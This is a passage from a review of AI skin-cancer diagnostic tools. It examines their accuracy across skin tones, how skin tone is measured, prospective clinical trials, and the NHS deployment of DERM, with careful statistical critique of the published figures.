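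Another possible remedy, for general chatbots, is to tell the model the patient's skin type. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed all 656 DDI photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for a diagnosis four times per image, once with no skin type, once with the right one and twice with a wrong one. Supplying a skin type did not significantly improve accuracy, though Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT (odds ratio 2.32). The researchers also counted what they called lethal misses, which average accuracy can hide. These were cases in which a confirmed cancer was missing from the model's three suggested diagnoses.

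Researchers keep reusing DDI because there are few alternatives. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* used 324 of its images, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* used 102 to test phone apps. If those 102 images had the same mix as the full collection, only about seven showed cancer on dark skin. Tests that share DDI's 48 images of cancer on dark skin are also not fully independent of each other. DDI has been public since 2022, so a recent model may have been trained on it.

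SCIN is a public collection of photographs that patients took themselves. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) tested SkinGPT-4 on 600 SCIN cases, balanced across the six skin types. The balance keeps lighter types from dominating the average, but with 100 cases per type, an accuracy of 50% still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN to test three general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Dermatologists diagnosed the SCIN cases from the photographs, so any weakness they have on dark skin may also affect the reference diagnoses.

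### How researchers measure skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale is itself a source of error. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) explains that the scale's inventor developed it mainly for white populations. It represents dark skin poorly and leaves out differences in hue. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* adds that comparative studies have questioned the scale's validity and repeatability as a measure of fairness in AI.

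Errors in labelling skin tone usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity is 90% on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and a fifth of the patients in each of two equal groups belong in the other. The measured sensitivities will be 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. This matters less for DDI than for collections labelled from photographs alone, because the DDI researchers had notes from clinic visits and disagreed with them in under 1% of cases.

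Merging skin types can also worsen performance. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, King (2025) trained classifiers to separate benign from malignant lesions using images grouped as Fitzpatrick types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. Classifiers trained for one group generally did better than a single classifier trained on a balanced mixture, and merging the two lighter groups could make performance worse. King concludes that researchers should replace the Fitzpatrick scale with one that better represents the range of human skin tones.

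One candidate is the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten shades designed to cover the world's population more evenly. However, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone in a photograph by more than one step on the scale.

Another is the individual typology angle, which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) defines as

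ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π,

where L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its position between blue and yellow. Higher values mean lighter skin. With b* at 15, a lightness of 70 gives 53° and a lightness of 40 gives −34°. The angle is continuous and needs no human judge, but a dim photograph that recorded the lighter skin at 60 instead of 70 would lower its value from 53° to 34°. Kalb and colleagues, whose work the same paper extends, found that four ways of estimating skin colour from dermoscopic images disagreed substantially.

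A spectrophotometer avoids this difficulty by measuring the light that the skin reflects. Clinical experts recommended it to NICE, which originally described it as the ideal method in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025). NICE revised its text on the subject in March 2026 after feedback on clinical practice, according to its *Update information*. In the current plan, NICE asks hospitals to record skin tone using Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale.

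### Equal results from very few cancers

In some tests, algorithms have performed no worse on darker skin. Chiou and colleagues tested four algorithms on MIDAS, a set of biopsied lesions. One of them, ModelDerm, had an accuracy of 78% on skin types III to VI and 59% on types I and II. Accuracy can look high in a group with few cancers, so the researchers also compared F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value. ModelDerm's F1 score was also higher on types III to VI, but by a smaller margin (0.57 versus 0.53).

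This contradicts the DDI results less directly than it seems to. Only 16.8% of the MIDAS patients, about 134 people, had skin of types III to VI. Grouping those types together could hide a failure on types V and VI, where ModelDerm did badly in DDI. ModelDerm was also trained on Asian patients, so many people in the group may have had skin similar to that in its training data. The lead of 0.04 could also be due to chance, because the group was so small.

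The evidence on DERM matters more, because the algorithm is already in use. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes DERM's performance in people with black or brown skin as similar to its performance in the broader population. The main studies can hardly support this, since only 0% and 1% of participants had black skin in the two for which NICE gives figures.

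Early data from two hospital trusts added little evidence on darker skin. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers 159 lesions on skin of types V and VI, 94 of which had a final diagnosis. Of these 94, one was a basal cell carcinoma and one was a very early squamous cancer. DERM correctly referred both, but with only two cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

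*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, by the consultancy Edge Health, reports a more impressive result from a larger set of lesions. DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma, the share of lesions it cleared that were not melanomas, was 100% in a group of 976 lesions on skin types V and VI, and 99.8% in a group of 29,292 on types I to IV. These figures are hard to interpret because negative predictive value is almost always high when a disease is rare. If two of the 976 lesions had been melanomas, a program that cleared every lesion would also have scored 99.8%.

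Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, says the algorithm has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in patients with skin types V and VI since 2020. The company says this group makes up 6–8% of its NHS cases, which come from more than 260,000 patients. It does not say how many cancers the group had. DERM would need to have identified at least 72 cancers without missing any for the 95% confidence interval to rule out a sensitivity below 95%.

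A single miss widens the range considerably. If an algorithm finds 19 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 75% to 99.9%. (A common approximation gives 76% to 99%.) At the lower limit, the true sensitivity is the value at which 19 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

20 × 0.75¹⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.025.

Twenty cancer cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, at which a system would miss five times as many cancers as at 95%. Researchers can also produce a false alarm by checking many small groups and reporting the worst. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing the subgroups in advance and reporting the uncertainty for each. Researchers may also need to repeat the check after retraining a system, since D'Amour and colleagues found signs that the gap in performance between skin types can vary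 between networks trained in the same way.

Because of this uncertainty, NICE and NHS England recommend that a healthcare professional also review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals to use DERM with this review in place while the company collects more evidence, and NHS England wants the review to continue for the full three years of evidence collection. The review matters most when DERM has classified a lesion as benign, because a dermatologist sees the other cases anyway. It reduces the time DERM saves, but only for a small share of patients.

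The second reader is an uncertain safeguard, because dermatologists also did worse on dark skin in both DDI and the experiment by Groh and colleagues, and may miss some of the same cancers. The test also excludes the skin cancers most particular to these patients. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have suspicious lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM is not suitable for assessing, so patients with such lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist.

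There is also an argument for using DERM sooner in patients with dark skin. According to Skin Analytics, doctors more often place these patients on routine waiting lists by mistake, where they may wait up to a year. Even if DERM is less accurate on dark skin, it could still make fewer of these mistakes, depending on how much accuracy it loses, which nobody has measured well. In March 2026, NICE stopped treating the comparison between DERM and remote assessment by dermatologists as essential, but it still rates the evidence on skin types V and VI as limited and will not recommend routine use without more.

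Hospitals could collect enough evidence on DERM's sensitivity in patients with dark skin if they pooled their data, but no single hospital is likely to see enough cancers. Researchers would need roughly 65 cancers in these patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%. GPs in England referred about 650,000 people for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24. If 6% of them had cancer, as NICE's figures suggest, and 0.5% of those cancers were in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, there would be about 195 such cancers a year. To reach 65, DERM would have to assess about one in nine of them over three years.

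## Prospective studies of diagnostic accuracy

The algorithm that won the 2018 ISIC challenge had outperformed experts on stored images. In the most direct test of that result, Menzies and colleagues tried the algorithm in two specialist clinics, one in Australia and one in Austria, where it analyzed new photographs and the doctors could examine the patients.

### The 2018 winner in two clinics

The researchers fitted mobile phones with a simple optical attachment and ran two algorithms on the pictures, the 2018 winner (which they call the ISIC algorithm) and a newer seven-class algorithm of their own. The 124 patients had 172 suspicious pigmented lesions, which doctors had already booked for removal or biopsy, and 84 were malignant. Specialists and novices (dermatology trainees and junior doctors) diagnosed the same lesions. Matin and Dinnes give the total scores, and Laiouar-Pedari and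 colleagues give the melanoma counts.

| Correct diagnoses | Specialists | Seven-class algorithm | ISIC algorithm | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas (55) | 34 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| Other lesions (117) | 91 | 99 | 96 | 67 |
| All lesions (172) | 125 (73%) | 127 (74%) | 105 (61%) | 90 (52%) |

The ISIC algorithm led the novices by 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 18.0. Menzies and colleagues describe the algorithm as significantly superior, although this interval includes zero. The lead came entirely from lesions other than melanoma, and the algorithm recognised 14 fewer melanomas than the novices did.

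The system labelled only 11 of the 172 lesions as melanoma, and nine of those labels were correct. This suggests that it could distinguish some melanomas from other lesions but used the label too rarely. A rule that favoured melanoma more strongly might have caught some of the 46 melanomas it missed, though we can't tell how many from these counts.

The phones and the choice of lesions cannot fully explain the poor result, because the seven-class algorithm, tested with the same phones on the same lesions, classified 22 more correctly. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues attribute its better result to larger and more diverse training data. That is plausible, but the algorithms may also differ in other ways, so one comparison cannot isolate the cause.

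The seven-class algorithm was almost as accurate as the specialists on malignant and benign lesions combined, but it did worse on malignant lesions and better on benign ones. It identified the right type for 53 of the 84 malignant lesions and 74 of the 88 benign ones, compared with 62 and 63 for the specialists. Some of the algorithm's errors may have been harmless, since a doctor would still remove a melanoma that it had labelled as another cancer. Matin and Dinnes point out that the study did not evaluate how doctors would have acted on the wrong diagnoses. The study also excluded non-pigmented lesions, lesions of 3 mm or less and patients with skin types above III, so neither algorithm's result applies to them.

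### Finding 18 cancers among 5,696 lesions

Diagnosing a lesion that a doctor has already picked out is easier than finding a dangerous one among all of a patient's moles. In a second study, Menzies and colleagues assessed 5,696 pigmented lesions from all over the bodies of 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 were malignant, about one in 316. Doctors and algorithms had to choose whether to dismiss each lesion, biopsy it or monitor it for three months.

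The researchers scored these decisions in two ways. When they counted monitoring as dismissal, the best version of the seven-class algorithm was correct 0.5 percentage points less often than the specialists (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.7). When they counted monitoring a malignant lesion as a biopsy, it was correct 0.4 points less often (0.05 to 0.8).

These differences look small because almost every lesion was harmless. A program that called all 5,696 lesions harmless would be right 99.7% of the time. Half a percentage point is about 28 lesions, and since only 18 were malignant, at least ten of the 28 must be needless biopsies. The accuracy figures do not show how many of the 18 cancers each side would have missed, which matters more to patients.

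The comparison with novices depended on how monitoring was scored. The algorithm was 0.4 points worse than novices when monitoring counted as dismissal, and 0.4 points better (0.0 to 0.9) when monitoring a cancer counted as catching it. It therefore outperformed novices only if a three-month wait is acceptable for a melanoma.

A better rule might narrow the gap with the specialists. According to Matin and Dinnes, the researchers built five management algorithms by applying different combinations of thresholds to the diagnostic scores, and three of the five did worse than both groups of doctors. The reference standard may also have helped the doctors, because where there was no biopsy, the correct answer came from older photographs, monitoring or remote diagnosis, all of which involve human judgement.

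### ADAE with its threshold fixed in advance

In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE, the algorithm that won the 2020 ISIC challenge, on patients in the clinic. Before enrolling anyone, they fixed its threshold at the value where it had caught 95% of the melanomas in the challenge images. They predicted that ADAE would catch at least 90% of melanomas in the clinic, and calculated that they needed 86 melanomas to have an 80% chance of confirming this if its true sensitivity was 95%.

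Eleven dermatologists in New York and New Jersey enrolled 435 patients with 603 lesions, all of which they intended to biopsy. ADAE flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%), which was consistent with the prediction. It also flagged 318 of the other 508 lesions, so its specificity was 37.4%. If the dermatologists had biopsied only the lesions ADAE flagged, they would have avoided biopsying 190 lesions that were not melanomas and missed three melanomas.

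The dermatologists did not invite every eligible patient, so the researchers checked whether the enrolled group was unusual. They ran ADAE on 408 similar lesions that doctors had biopsied outside the study during the same period. ADAE flagged all 25 melanomas among them, with a specificity of 34.7%.

ADAE's AUC in the challenge almost exactly matched its AUC in the clinic when the comparison was limited to biopsied challenge images, which showed the kind of lesion examined in the clinical study. The AUC was 0.854 on those images and 0.857 in the clinic. On the full set of challenge images it was 0.949, but that set included many lesions without a biopsy, which are usually easier to classify.

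The specificity was less dependable, because it varied with the doctor. One dermatologist contributed 389 of the 603 lesions and biopsied about 17 for every melanoma found. ADAE's specificity on this doctor's lesions was 45%. Another biopsied only about two lesions per melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 56 of that doctor's lesions, so its advice would have prevented no biopsies. Without the first dermatologist's patients, ADAE cleared about 25 of 142 benign lesions, or 18%, which is close to its poor specificity on MIDAS. Doctors who biopsy sparingly leave out many of the easy moles that other doctors would biopsy, so the algorithm gets mostly hard ones.

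The dermatologists also estimated the chance of melanoma for each lesion, and their AUC was 0.780, well below ADAE's. This comparison disadvantages the dermatologists because they had already excluded every lesion they considered safe, so the study measured only how well they could rank the rest.

After seeing ADAE's score, the dermatologists raised their AUC to 0.816 and said they would now skip the biopsy for 175 lesions, four of which were invasive melanomas. ADAE had flagged three of those four. The decisions were hypothetical, since every patient had the biopsy, but they suggest that users of a sensitive algorithm can still miss cases it flags.

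### The same algorithm in eight German hospitals

In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE on a much larger group. Between 2021 and 2023, doctors at eight German university hospitals photographed 1,910 suspected melanomas before removing them. They took six dermoscopic pictures of each lesion from varying angles. The researchers averaged ADAE's scores across the six, used one hospital's lesions to choose a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85%, and then tested that threshold on 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals.

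| | Melanomas recognised, of 653 | Other lesions cleared, of 918 |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 (92.2%) | 618 (67.3%) |
| Dermatologists | 479 (73.4%) | 760 (82.8%) |

ADAE recognised 123 more melanomas than the dermatologists and raised 142 more false alarms, a trade-off that most doctors would accept. But the doctors removed every lesion in the study, so no melanoma went untreated because a dermatologist had failed to identify it. The dermatologists labelled 73.4% of the melanomas as melanoma, and their group included doctors who had not finished their specialist training.

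ADAE's lead in balanced accuracy, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure, was small (79.8% against 78.1%), and the two confidence intervals overlap. The paper nevertheless reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵, which appears to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same lesions as though each were new evidence. The p-value reported for sensitivity and specificity, 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵, is what the test gives when all 1,000 pairs differ in the same direction. Such a p-value depends on the number of resamplings and provides little information about the patients.

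Sensitivity was consistently high across the seven hospitals, ranging from 88% to 96%, with all above the 85% target. Specificity varied more, from 33% to 80%. At the hospital with the lowest specificity, ADAE cleared only nine of 27 benign lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 16. That hospital's patients were older and had larger, less pigmented lesions, all of which made ADAE less reliable elsewhere too.

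ADAE's overall sensitivity is also an unreliable guide to how well it detects small melanomas. ADAE recognised 96% of melanomas wider than 15 mm but only 73% of those between 3 and 6 mm. The dermatologists recognised just 42% of the smaller group, so ADAE's lower sensitivity there is hardly a reason not to use it.

Heinlein and colleagues suggest that doctors and ADAE would do better together, because at least one of them was right about 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. A clinic could achieve both figures only if it knew whether to believe the doctor or ADAE each time they disagreed. If it acted whenever either one suspected melanoma, sensitivity would be 95.4%, but specificity would fall to 59% because only 545 benign lesions were cleared by both. If it acted only when both suspected it, specificity would be 90.7% and sensitivity 70%.

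### One product in Canada and Australia

*The use of noninvasive imaging techniques in the diagnosis of melanoma* (MacLellan, Price and colleagues, 2021) compared several devices on the same patients in Halifax, Canada, without funding from the manufacturers. Surgeons removed all 209 lesions, whatever the doctors or devices had concluded, and 59 were melanomas. Moleanalyzer Pro, the commercial network that had scored well on stored images, had a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 78.8% for melanoma.

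The dermatologists who examined the patients had a sensitivity of 96.6%, but they recommended removing 106 of the 150 benign lesions, a specificity of 29.3%. (The paper gives 32.2%, which does not match its counts.) MacLellan and colleagues counted every recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma. Doctors may remove a lesion that is probably harmless to be safe, so this scoring raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. In the German study, a melanoma counted as found only if the doctor diagnosed it as melanoma. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between the 97% of melanomas that dermatologists found in Halifax and the 73% they found in Germany.

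Moleanalyzer Pro did much worse in Queensland. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested it on 373 biopsied lesions, 114 of them melanomas, at two general practices that specialise in skin cancer. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, it flagged 72 of the melanomas (63.2% sensitivity) and 120 of the 259 other lesions (53.7% specificity). The AUC was 0.60 at one clinic and 0.62 at the other, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 on Haenssle's stored images.

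The AUC was so close to chance that no other threshold could have made the system accurate. One likely reason for the poor result is that most of the Queensland melanomas were at the earliest stage, before invading deeper tissue, and none of the invasive ones was thicker than 1 mm. This may not fully explain the result, because the product also missed eight of the 29 invasive melanomas, and nearly half of the Halifax melanomas were at the earliest stage too. Another likely reason is that the Queensland doctors had over ten years' experience with dermoscopy and may have biopsied few lesions that were easy to rule out. This cannot be checked, because the study reports no doctors' diagnoses for comparison.

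### An app in Swedish primary care

General practitioners have more to gain from such a system, because the lead that algorithms had on stored images was largest over generalists. Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support*, tested a phone app at 36 primary care centres in Sweden. Doctors used it on 253 lesions that worried them, then referred the patient or removed the lesion regardless of the app's result. Twenty-one of the lesions were melanomas. The app's AUC was 0.960, and the paper reports a "maximum" sensitivity and specificity of 95.2% and 84.5%.

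Those figures are for the best point on the curve, which the researchers could identify only once they had the diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification*, an EBM Focus commentary for clinicians, reports the results that doctors saw on their phones: the app classified 44% of the lesions as showing evidence of melanoma and missed one melanoma. It therefore flagged about 111 lesions, 20 of them correctly, so its specificity in use was about 61%. Sensitivity was still 95.2%, but more than twice as many patients with harmless lesions would have received a warning as at the best point on the curve.

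With 21 melanomas, the exact 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 76% to almost 100%. The true sensitivity could also be lower than the count suggests, because dermatologists judged 119 of the lesions benign without a biopsy, according to EBM Focus. One of the researchers had co-founded the company that makes the app, so an independent trial would be useful.

The app added something to the doctors' judgement. Eight of the 20 melanomas it flagged were lesions that the doctors had not rated as highly suspicious, though they had been worried enough to refer or biopsy them. AJMC's *AI-Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma* quotes the researchers' warning that using such an app on all of a patient's lesions could produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. At a specificity of 61%, the app would have raised about 2,200 false alarms on the 5,678 benign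 lesions in Menzies's management study. The real number would probably be lower, because most of those moles had not worried anyone.

### What the pooled averages hide

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 patients. Average sensitivity was 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, and specificity was 75.6% for AI and 75.3% for dermatologists. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that AI performs at the level of dermatologists.

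The lack of a significant difference can mean that AI and the dermatologists perform alike or that the data are too weak to tell them apart. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 63.6% to 94.5% for AI and 67.5% to 88.1% for the dermatologists. If the two averages are treated as independent, AI could find anywhere from about 16 fewer melanomas in every 100 to 21 more, and a hospital would not consider performance equivalent at either extreme.

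To demonstrate equivalence, researchers must first choose the largest difference they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within it. In Menzies's study, the interval for the seven-class algorithm's accuracy relative to specialists ran from 6.9 percentage points worse to 9.2 better. That would establish equivalence with a margin of ten points but not five.

Individual results can also skew the averages. The AI figure is the unweighted mean of ten results from five studies. Menzies's ISIC algorithm contributed one result, with a sensitivity of 16.4%. Four came from a single study that tested two versions of DERM at two hospitals. One of these four is based on 18 melanomas but counts as much as another based on 140. Readers can recalculate the mean from the counts in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues.

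| Results included | AI's mean sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All ten | 80.9% |
| All except the ISIC algorithm | 88.1% |
| All except the four for DERM | 69.5% |
| One average for each of the five studies | 79.1% |

AI can look much better or much worse than dermatologists, depending on which results are included. The dermatologists' average also changes, rising from 78.6% to 82.6% when the novices from Menzies's study are excluded. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026) pooled six AI results, none of them for DERM, using a statistical model instead of a plain mean. It found that AI had lower sensitivity but slightly higher specificity than doctors using dermoscopy.

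Most of the studies behind the averages tested only AI or only dermatologists, so the two averages come largely from different patients. Only three studies allowed a comparison on the same lesions, and in all three AI had higher specificity and lower sensitivity than dermatologists. In one of them, a 2023 German trial by Winkler's group, Moleanalyzer Pro found 81.6% of melanomas and dermatologists found 84.2%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues call the sensitivities comparable. Their list of examples includes the ISIC algorithm's specificity of 98.3% but omits its sensitivity of 16.4%.

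Nine of the 11 studies preselected their patients, which Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect to make sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The melanomas that nobody noticed matter more or less depending on how a clinic uses the algorithm.

Suppose a clinic's patients have 100 melanomas and the doctors suspect 85 of them. An algorithm flags 68 of those 85, so a study of suspicious lesions reports a sensitivity of 80%. If the algorithm would flag only six of the 15 melanomas that the doctors overlooked, its sensitivity across the whole clinic is 74%. Using it to decide which suspicious lesions to leave alone would make patients worse off, because the clinic would remove 68 melanomas instead of 85. Using it on every lesion might find six of the melanomas that the doctors overlooked. A study that enrols only suspicious lesions can measure the first effect but not the second.

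### Which benchmark results carried over

How well benchmarks predicted absolute performance depended on how closely they resembled the clinic. ADAE's sensitivity stayed near or above its target in New York, in Germany and on MIDAS because its users had aimed for high sensitivity and set the threshold on lesions like those it would assess. Its specificity was still unpredictable, so a hospital that wants to know how many biopsies ADAE would prevent has to test it on lesions that its own doctors would biopsy. Even the AUC can fall sharply, as Moleanalyzer Pro's did in Queensland.

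The algorithms' lead over clinicians was the benchmark result that held up worst in practice. In the 2018 contest, the three best algorithms led the experts by 22 percentage points (85% to 63%). In Menzies's clinics, the winning algorithm trailed the specialists by 12. About 24 points of this 34-point change came from the algorithm's lower score and about ten from the specialists' higher one. The split is rough because the lesions and doctors were different, but it suggests that a benchmark can underrate doctors as well as overrate an algorithm. Newer systems have come closer to specialists or overtaken them on some measures, though in Germany and New York they did so only on lesions doctors had already picked out.

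There is much less evidence on whether benchmark rankings hold in the clinic, because few researchers test a contest's losing systems there. ADAE finished ahead of more than 3,300 teams, but none of these studies compared it with the runner-up. In Halifax, Moleanalyzer Pro correctly identified only three more of the 59 melanomas than its older sister product. The seven-class algorithm clearly outperformed the 2018 champion, which shows that a newer system can be better on real patients, but nobody can tell whether the benchmark would have predicted this without the newer algorithm's score on the 2018 images.

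Algorithms that rank close together on a benchmark can also perform very differently in the clinic. When Marchetti and colleagues ran ADAE on the 2018 test images, its AUC was 0.932, against 0.928 for that year's top-ranked algorithm. In the clinic, ADAE flagged 97% of melanomas, while the 2018 winner, tested on different patients, recognised 16%. Their decision rules also differed, which AUC does not take into account. ADAE used a threshold chosen to catch 95% of melanomas, while the 2018 winner had to pick one of seven diagnoses.

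## Performance of deployed medical AI

In most of the prospective studies, doctors went ahead with the biopsy regardless of the algorithm's result. In England's National Health Service (NHS), DERM's result can determine whether a dermatologist sees the patient. Its performance there depends partly on which patients it assesses, who checks its decisions and whether anyone later finds out the correct diagnosis.

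### From referral to discharge

GPs refer patients with suspected skin cancer to an urgent pathway, where they should get a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), by Lucy Thomas and colleagues, describes how hospital trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk added DERM to this pathway. A photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's history, checks that each lesion is suitable and photographs it with a smartphone fitted with a dermoscopic lens. DERM then labels the lesion as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of two precancers, an atypical mole or benign.

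If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway. NHS England says these patients are advised to monitor their lesions and return if any of them change. A hospital dermatologist looks at everyone else's pictures and decides who needs an appointment or a biopsy. In many services, a dermatologist also checks DERM's proposed discharges, a step the NHS calls a second read.

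Staff do not use DERM for patients who are under 18 or have more than three lesions. They also exclude lesions that are ulcerated, previously biopsied, too large for the lens, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, and lesions on the nails, palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM did not assess 3,575 of the 14,500 patients. *Response* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common reasons as lesion size (786), ulceration (693), hair, tattoos or scars (588), and problems with the network or image quality (498).

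Cancer was probably more common among the excluded patients. In a commentary on the 2023 paper, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) count 1,833 patients with skin cancer among the 14,500, but the accuracy figures for DERM cover only 1,150 cancers. Few patients refused to let the researchers use their data, so most of the other 683 cancers were probably in patients DERM never assessed. That would put the cancer rate at roughly 18% among the excluded patients and 11% among the rest. The exclusions protect patients, because a dermatologist sees their lesions instead, but they also mean DERM's results do not apply to everyone a GP refers.

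### Birmingham and West Suffolk

Skin Analytics switched to another version of the algorithm in April 2022, partway through the study. It had set both versions' thresholds to find at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas and precancers. The table combines the two trusts' results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled as cancer | 871 of 902 (96.6%) | 246 of 248 (99.2%) |
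| Cancers, precancers and atypical moles referred | 1,983 of 2,117 (93.7%) | 895 of 1,018 (87.9%) |
| Benign lesions cleared | 1,561 of 3,227 (48.4%) | 1,609 of 2,209 (72.8%) |

DERM's sensitivity for cancer stayed high, as ADAE's did, and the developers of both had chosen thresholds to achieve this. Specificity changed much more, so a hospital that relied on version A's results would have underestimated how many patients version B could discharge. Version B referred all 248 cancers, labelling two of them as precancers, but it cleared 123 of the 770 precancers and atypical moles, which sensitivity for cancer does not count. These lesions are less urgent than cancers, but a dermatologist might still have wanted to treat or monitor some of them.

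Dermatologists working with Skin Analytics checked all 3,344 patients whom DERM had marked for discharge. They disagreed with DERM about 1,317 patients and sent them to the hospital, where doctors found 12 cancers, or one for about every 110 patients sent. All 12 were in patients whom version A had marked for discharge. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, concluded that the evidence was strong enough to remove the dermatologists' second read for low-risk lesions.

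Anderson and colleagues objected that many of the cancers seemed to be missing from the data on version B. Between the two periods, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell at both sites, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A new algorithm cannot change how many referred patients have cancer. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers analysed the data.

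Thomas and colleagues replied that they had not counted waiting patients as benign, but accepted that further missed cancers might emerge. They pointed out that the first period's results, which did not have this problem, were also good.

The delays probably do not explain all of version B's improvement. At version A's rate of 12 cancers per 6,154 patients assessed, the second read should have caught about nine among version B's 4,774 patients. If half the results were still outstanding, four or five should already have appeared, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. But patients DERM had labelled benign may have waited longer than average for a biopsy, which would make a count of zero less surprising.

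Nobody who went home under either version had returned with a cancer by the end of the study. This is weak evidence that version B missed no cancers, because it had been in use for only about six months. A slow-growing basal cell carcinoma could easily go unnoticed for that long, and a patient who did notice one might go to another hospital. For lesions without a biopsy, the study treated a dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that dermatologists working from images detect 94.9% of cancers, which means that dermatologists would call about one cancer in 20 benign.

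### The first three months in Greater Manchester

Earnshaw and colleagues studied DERM at a hospital department in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. Based on DERM's results, 711 of the 1,230 lesions went straight to a face-to-face appointment. A dermatologist first reviewed the images of the other 519, either because DERM could not analyse them (208) or because its result made the patient a candidate for discharge (311). The researchers then compared the biopsy results with DERM's labels and with the diagnoses of the dermatologists who examined the patients.

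| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 28.6% | 61.6% |
| Right type of lesion | 51.6% | 75.5% |

To calculate the dermatologists' sensitivity, the researchers used the first diagnosis on the surgical request form. A dermatologist who wrote "atypical mole" and removed a melanoma therefore counted as having missed it. Because the dermatologists had requested a biopsy of every lesion in the comparison, DERM's higher sensitivity does not mean that they would have left more cancers untreated. The dermatologists could also see DERM's diagnosis, which may have influenced their own.

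DERM got only 91 of 318 diagnoses exactly right, not many more than the referring GPs, who got 71 of 316. This is a harsh test of DERM, whose label is not meant to be the most likely diagnosis. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that DERM should report only whether a lesion is likely to be malignant, precancerous or benign, so that it does not mislead dermatologists.

The percentages imply that DERM recognised about 141 of 148 cancers. It labelled three of the seven it missed as actinic keratosis, a precancer, and one of these three was an invasive melanoma. All three patients still got a face-to-face appointment, but they might have waited much longer at a hospital that gives precancers low priority.

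DERM had labelled the other four cancers benign, and the patients would have gone home if no dermatologist had checked. One had a squamous cell carcinoma and three had basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The dermatologist reviewed 311 proposed discharges and sent 80 for an appointment, which is 20 extra appointments for each cancer found. The four cancers were 1.3% of the 311, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 3.3% because there were so few cases. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

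The researchers count 274 lesions discharged before a face-to-face appointment as appointments saved by the AI. But a dermatologist had looked at the images of all 274, and 43 of the lesions were apparently among those DERM could not analyse. Dermatologists reviewing photographs without any AI might have saved many of the same appointments.

### Verification bias and the 21% specificity

The specificity of 21% covers only biopsied lesions. Dermatologists seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless to them, so the figure leaves out most of the easy cases, which is a form of verification bias. It therefore does not mean that DERM clears only about one in five of the harmless lesions that GPs refer.

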